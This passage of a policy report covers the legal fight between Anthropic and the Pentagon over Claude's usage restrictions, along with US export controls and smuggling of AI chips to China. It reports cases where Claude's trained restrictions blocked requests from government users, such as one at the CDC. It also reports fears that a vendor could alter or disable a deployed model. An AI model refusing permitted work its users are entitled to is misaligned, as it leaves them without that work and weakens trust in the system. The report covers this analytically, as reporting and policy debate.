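Forced retraining would raise a free-speech question that courts left open in 2016. The FBI wanted Apple to write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and Apple argued that this was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case. Hegseth never issued his order, so the act's reach over AI models remains untested.

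### Lost contracts and exclusion

A government's simplest response to a refusal is to stop buying from the supplier. A federal agency can let a contract expire or end it early for its own convenience, usually paying for the work already done. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement, awarded in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years.

Exclusion does more damage because it also stops other contractors from using the supplier in their work for the agency. Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a company as a "supply chain risk". Both require officials to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

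| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | An agency's information technology more generally |
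| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

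In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

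At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. He threatened otherwise to either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

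Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. Just over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, and he made it formal on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

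Civilian agencies acted even faster. The Treasury, the State Department and others dropped Claude within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The government wanted permission for uses that Anthropic couldn't have detected anyway. But breaking the terms secretly would have carried legal risks and required the cooperation of contractors who had also agreed to them.

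### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied partly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

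The evidence didn't support that warning. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here," which makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

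Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252 and blocked the wider bans, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. She had no power over the designation under the 2018 act, because Congress had assigned challenges to such designations to the D.C. Circuit.

The appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case number 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and on more than one occasion those restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. (Lin had discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.)

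The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

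Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is the majority's best factual point, because a supplier that can't alter an installed model can still decide how the next one will behave.

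A dispute over an overseas operation also troubled the judges. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. Bot Mutiny reports that press accounts in the court record named the contractor as Palantir and linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Lin had noted that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to this use.

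The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's opinions, had caused the exclusion. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship and acted only after the company rejected "all lawful uses". The majority also thought any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and Hegseth still turned it down on 3 June. The majority accepted Hegseth's "clean break" as an alternative to examining every contractor's use of Claude.

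Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Read that way, it covers subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she thought the act didn't authorise the exclusion, she didn't address the free-speech question.

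The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, which is narrower. The rulings differ much more on why Hegseth acted. The timing is some evidence for Katsas's view, and Michael's complaints about the press are some evidence for Lin's.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticised the majority for relying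 on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it and noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the ruling means for chip and cloud suppliers

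If the ruling stands, cloud providers may be more exposed under the 2018 act than Anthropic was. The act explicitly covers cloud computing services. A cloud provider can also suspend an account immediately, whereas Anthropic could influence only future versions of Claude. If a provider announced that it might cut off a military unit, the Pentagon would have a stronger argument that the provider could "deny" the use of its product.

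The location checks and usage limits described earlier could also count against a chipmaker, because a chip that its maker can slow down or switch off is easier to "manipulate" as the majority uses the word.

The threat of exclusion also raises the expected cost of refusing. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is at least ten times the annual value of its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. In the earlier example with ten suppliers, giving up $100 million in profit was worthwhile only for a manager who valued preventing the weapon at more than $258 million. If refusing also carries a 25% chance of an exclusion that costs $2 billion, the expected cost rises to $600 million and the threshold to about $1.5 billion.

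Anthropic's own losses may be smaller than it claims. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation during the case and noted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. It also cited evidence that the refusal had attracted new customers, including his message telling employees that Claude had become the second most popular app in the App Store. Refusing an unpopular contract can win customers for a consumer brand, but probably not for a company that sells memory chips to server makers.

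### Could the government have cut off Anthropic's compute?

On 27 February, Hegseth announced that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including business unrelated to Pentagon contracts. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All four companies do business with the Pentagon. Hegseth named none of them, but taken literally, the ban would have forced each to choose between the military and Anthropic. Amazon and Google might also have had to give up their investments in Anthropic.

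This would have used the chokepoint against Anthropic, the supplier that refused. Anthropic could hardly have found replacement compute elsewhere, because the companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract own most of the AI chips outside China that anyone can rent in large numbers.

The formal designations were much narrower. By April the Pentagon had barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit noted that they could still use Claude in work for other customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said in March that they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and there is no public sign that any of them withheld computing from Anthropic. Lin called the wider ban a "secondary boycott" and held that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Section 3252 does not let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business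 with a company.

The cloud providers also had a financial reason to resist. In November 2025, Anthropic had promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft alone, more than three times the maximum value of the Pentagon's cloud contract. A smaller developer would have been much easier for its suppliers to drop. A government can also use its regulation of mergers, exports and power stations to put pressure on a cloud provider without mentioning a contract.

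### Who replaced Anthropic, and on what terms

On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the principle Anthropic had rejected, that the Pentagon could use its models for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software instead of handing them over. A few days later, after critics said the surveillance clause was too weak, OpenAI announced stronger wording.

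Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". As a competitor, he had reason to say so, but the weapons clause does leave much to the Pentagon's discretion. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. Google's April agreement contains a similar exception. By 1 May, the Pentagon had named eight companies as suppliers for its classified work.

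The government signed a replacement within hours, but switching took longer because contractors had built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon gave its offices until about 1 September to remove Claude. Not every agency wanted to switch. In April, Anthropic offered the government early access to Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. The government evidently thought the available substitutes were worse for some purposes.

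### China's powers over its suppliers

China's government has broader legal powers and needs them less often. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for an investigation. If the country mobilises for war, the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, which could easily include data centres. Owners must hand over the property and are entitled to compensation.

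Chinese officials respond to foreign criticism of the intelligence law by pointing out that it also requires agencies to respect citizens' rights. That requirement offers companies less protection because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company cannot challenge a demand before an independent court the way Anthropic did.

The state also owns all or part of many suppliers. State-controlled groups are the largest shareholders in the foundry SMIC. China Telecom and China Mobile, both state-controlled, run large cloud businesses. Alibaba and Tencent are private, but state investors have taken small stakes in some of their subsidiaries, sometimes with the right to appoint a director. Companies must also provide for Communist Party branches where the party's rules call for them.

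Informal pressure may matter more than formal orders. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. Regulators cited changes in the rules, but other executives probably noticed the timing, and would likely supply the army without waiting for a formal order.

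No large Chinese chip or cloud company appears to have publicly refused the Chinese military. That could mean none has objected, or that those that did kept quiet. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, but that is weak evidence of what it could refuse at home.

This difference gives American officials an argument against refusals. If American companies can withhold their best models and Chinese companies can't, refusals weaken only the American side. The argument is stronger against a complete refusal than against Anthropic's, which let the Pentagon use Claude for nearly everything else.

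### Data centres that governments own

A government can avoid most of these disputes by buying the hardware. A chipmaker that later objects to a new use can refuse only repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips, and such a refusal takes months or years to have much effect.

The US government already owns enough hardware to train a large model, so no cloud provider could stop it by refusing service. Each of the 44,000 processors in El Capitan, the nuclear weapons supercomputer, is about as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. At the rate assumed earlier, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 66 days. However, El Capitan is already used for other work, and the government would also need engineers who know how to train such a model.

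A customer whose cloud provider cuts it off can still use the chips it owns. For example, an intelligence agency that owns 300 chips and rents another 700 during heavy fighting would keep 30% of its capacity. If it used those chips for its most urgent work, such as choosing targets, and let translation and archiving wait, the refusal might stop the uses that the supplier objected to least.

Some government data centres are harder to classify. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions for American secret and top-secret work that have no connection to the public internet. The companies own the equipment and their security-cleared staff operate it, so they could in principle withdraw the service. A customer can run Google's air-gapped cloud on its own premises, which leaves Google with much less control after delivery.

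Anthropic likewise couldn't have switched off the copies of Claude already installed on Pentagon networks, even if it objected to how they were used. The Pentagon could have kept running them after the contract ended, legally or not, and would have lost only the newer versions. OpenAI has more control, if it is willing to use it, because it decided to keep its models in its own cloud deployment.

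### Who should decide how armies use AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a serious argument behind the rhetoric. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or cut off its funding, but nobody elected Amodei, and a company's principles can change with its owners or finances, as Google's did. Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses after taking the contract.

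Anthropic's lawyers replied that a government that dislikes a product's terms can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That answers most of the complaint about democracy, because the Pentagon still decides what it will do even when a supplier decides not to help. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about reliability, because the Pentagon had already built Claude into its systems when the dispute broke out. Clear terms at the start and a fixed notice period would solve much of that problem. Amodei's offer to help with the move away from Claude was a step in this direction.

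Developers also know things about their models that elected officials don't. If Anthropic's tests showed that Claude made too many mistakes to choose human targets, refusing was more like an engineer declining to certify a bridge than a company making foreign policy. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance rests more on a political judgment about what the law should prohibit. Lawmakers have a much better claim to settle that question, though they haven't done so.

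The objection to private vetoes gets stronger as the number of suppliers falls. When one of eight AI companies refuses, the Pentagon loses some time and quality. If ASML or TSMC refused, the Pentagon might have no alternative, and a few executives would be deciding what a country's army could have. Refusal is therefore easiest to defend when other suppliers can take the contract, but it also does the least to stop the weapon in that case.

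Even then, a refusal may change the terms of other suppliers' agreements. OpenAI and Google both wrote clauses about surveillance and autonomous weapons into their agreements after Anthropic raised those subjects publicly, and some employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon was still willing to negotiate wording. OpenAI might have asked for its clauses anyway, and the public can't check how the Pentagon applies them to classified work. But without the dispute, few people outside the Pentagon would have known that "all lawful uses" was becoming the standard term.

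## How well have export controls on AI chips held?

US export controls have kept China's AI companies short of computing power, but Chinese military bodies have still bought advanced chips a few at a time. These controls are the largest test so far of a mandated refusal to sell, because they bind every American supplier and many foreign ones. A smaller refusal in 2015 targeted weapons more directly.

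### Intel and the Tianhe-2 supercomputer

In 2013 China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with 80,000 Intel processors. NUDT planned to upgrade it with newer ones, but the US Commerce Department refused Intel a licence to supply them. In February 2015 the department added NUDT and three Chinese supercomputing centres to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The department said it believed NUDT's machines had a role in nuclear explosive activities.

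Sixteen months after the refusal, China unveiled a faster machine, Sunway TaihuLight, with 40,960 processors of Chinese design. It performed 93 quadrillion operations a second on the standard test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2. TaihuLight was almost certainly under way before the refusal, because 16 months is too short to design a new processor, manufacture it and build a supercomputer around it. The Sunway programme had also built a smaller machine with Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight therefore doesn't prove that the refusal backfired, though the refusal may have brought the programme more money.

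Tianhe-2's upgrade was about three years late. NUDT designed its own replacement for some of the Intel parts, and the upgraded machine first appeared in the TOP500 list in 2018. Any effect on China's nuclear weapons is hard to see. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. China already had working designs from its nuclear tests, which ended in 1996, so a shortage of processors probably did not limit its arsenal.

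TaihuLight is a poor guide to AI chips, which are harder to replace. It used ordinary memory, and its designers could make up for slow processors by using more of them. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and a more advanced foundry, and China has trouble supplying either.

### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly.

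| Date | US decision | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Restricted chips that exceeded limits on both speed and data exchange with other chips | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower data exchange |
| October 2023 | Dropped the data-exchange test and covered Chinese-owned firms abroad | Nvidia designed the H20, with much less computing speed |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Sales stopped, after China had imported almost $18 billion worth |
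| July 2025 | Lifted the H20 restriction | China restricted H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 sales case by case | Shipments stalled |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese-owned firms abroad still needed licences | Data centres could keep using chips they already had |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Existing providers got 90 days to apply |

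The first version of the controls left a large gap. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, and Chinese companies could buy it legally for about seven months in 2023. DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. This is plausible, since that many chips would finish the training in about 47 days at the rate assumed in earlier examples. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, pointed out in testimony to Congress that DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any use of H100s, because admitting it would mean confessing to breaking US law. Having a reason to hide their use is not evidence that DeepSeek used them.

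The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license the H200 and less advanced chips for China. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that, according to US records, officials have approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China. If all of them were H200s, they would provide more computing power than smugglers are thought to have brought in by the end of 2025. But approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described the shipments as stuck in "regulatory limbo" while Beijing promoted Chinese chips. In December 2026 Congress was moving to ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips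 to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the May 2026 guidance because its own changes had confused exporters. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement into a new worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce that rule. Exporters then asked whether they could sell to Chinese-owned firms in countries such as Malaysia without a licence. BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, that they still needed one. For the year before that, a supplier that wanted to sell could claim to be unsure whether the requirement still applied.

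### Estimates of smuggling

Researchers extrapolate from smuggling cases that become public, because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

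Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two methods. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or went to China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips in China, perhaps 38 to 150 in 2024, by each dealer's likely sales, which gave 700,000.

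The quarter is largely a guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. Two of the listed cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000. US prosecutors have charged Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but alleges that most of the rest went there too.

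Other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would provide, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

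Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently.

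Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after the rules tightened in October 2023. Allen found no public evidence of it before then, but industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. The timing makes sense because few buyers would have paid smugglers while they could still order H800s from Nvidia.

Smuggled chips usually go through front companies and intermediaries in third countries. Dealers in China can then sell them openly, because Chinese law doesn't forbid it. Epoch AI estimates that they resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price. That premium is good evidence that the controls make chips scarcer, but a defence ministry that needs 50 chips can easily pay it.

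The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) say that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. One plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China, but that is less than 0.3% of the smuggled total if Epoch AI's central estimate is right.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and its new Malaysian subsidiary quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. According to The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, most of these products came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspection of its sites had found servers with only about 86,000.

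Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 chips as possibly diverted. They may instead have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. But they make up more than a third of everything the company imported, and they outnumber the 29,000 chips in the 10^26 FLOP training example.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked whether somebody halted the Commerce inquiry at that point.

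Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports of an affair with Megaspeed's former chief executive. Some US officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence. Reuters couldn't verify the espionage claims, and China rejects them, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they were still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

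### What Chinese military bodies bought

Most smuggled chips probably go to commercial AI developers. The best public evidence about military buyers comes from procurement notices, which Chinese state bodies publish when they invite bids or award a contract.

Reuters reviewed such notices in January 2024 and found that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List because of its military work, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. A unit of the People's Liberation Army in Wuxi sought three A100s and later one H100. Tsinghua University, a civilian institution with some defence research, bought about 80 A100s after the 2022 controls.

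The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020, even though the United States had put it on the Entity List in 1997. Many of the chips were ordinary models widely available from resellers in China.

A notice inviting bids shows only that a unit wanted a chip. A contract award is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the seller delivered the chip or show how the buyer used it. Some chips may also have entered China legally before the controls. The records probably also leave out the most sensitive purchases, because armies don't usually publish those.

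At 40% of their peak speed, Harbin's six A100s could train YOLOv5x, the object detector described earlier, in about seven and a half hours. Controls that let through one chip in a thousand would still be very effective against a company that needs 29,000 chips, but nearly useless against a laboratory that needs six.

### Renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling chips that they couldn't legally buy, Chinese companies could rent them over the internet, because BIS didn't consider providing computing power through the cloud to be an export. It reached that conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein.

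INF Tech's use of 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, mentioned earlier, worked this way. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced the chips through an American server maker with a Chinese parent to an Indonesian telecoms company, which owned them. INF Tech said it did no research with military applications. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent had gained access to about 15,000 B200s through Datasection, a Japanese company. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 15,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 85 days at the efficiency assumed earlier. The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake. That listing doesn't by itself stop anyone from renting chips to Tencent.

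The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled technology, as it does for exports. On 16 November, the department acted under its existing powers by releasing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

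The rule's text covers data centres "wherever located" if they serve companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That includes Datasection's data centre in Japan. Press accounts of the rule varied, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that it restricts exports to data centres in the embargoed countries. The rule took effect when the government formally published it on 19 November, not when it was released. Data centres that already served such customers have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody will be able to judge how well the rule works for some time.

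Small rentals still don't need a licence under the rule. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. It also equals about 330 B200s. INF Tech's chips total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's about 45 times.

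At the rate in the worked example, 760 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. They could also run the system for transcribing and analysing a million hours of phone calls a day, which needed at most 680 chips. Other US rules still apply if the supplier knows that the customer is a military intelligence service, but the customer can hide this.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the chips at data centres that work together, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two sites. A provider also needs a licence if it buys chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. These systems run on the same chips as other AI, so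 someone has to check that the customer is actually using the chips for recommendations.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An Indonesian cloud provider may reasonably see the exemption as an advantage for its American competitors.

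The main argument for closing the rental route is that customers can train the same model on rented chips as on their own, then download it. DeepSeek-V3's parameters would take less than a minute to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, so ending the rental after training achieves very little. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such gaps for years.

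There is a case for allowing rentals, however. A provider can cut off a renter but not the owner of a smuggled chip. Rentals also leave records of who used how much compute, earn money for American companies and their partners, and give Chinese developers less reason to switch to Huawei. If the rule works, some of the demand it blocks will probably move to smugglers and Chinese chipmakers. These are good reasons to let ordinary companies rent under supervision, but poor reasons to rent 15,000 B200s to any customer whose army the United States is trying to hold back.

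The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past rentals "contestable", and BIS spent years telling companies that remote access was not an export. Because the rule regulates exports and transfers, it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

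### China's own chips

China has been much slower to replace foreign AI chips than it was to replace foreign supercomputer processors. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, is roughly half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

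High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei can't get foreign memory, its compute output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, mostly because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. Huawei also can't use ASML's EUV machines, because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

Some of Huawei's past chips also relied on foreign manufacturing. In 2024 investigators found that one of its AI chips contained a die made by TSMC (a die is the piece of silicon that does the computing). TSMC had made it for another Chinese company. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies. The November 2026 rule makes this harder to repeat because it gives designers in restricted countries fewer ways to persuade a foundry that their chips aren't AI chips.

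Huawei is still growing quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, it expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Its chips seem better suited to inference than to training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman likewise find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

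ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or about 14% of the world total. Epoch AI's import records suggest a share of about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. The two estimates for China differ partly because ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rented and Chinese-made chips make up most of ChinaTalk's total, so the November rule could remove much of it.

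### What would have happened without controls?

Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip development has accelerated as US controls have tightened, and that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they then published. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

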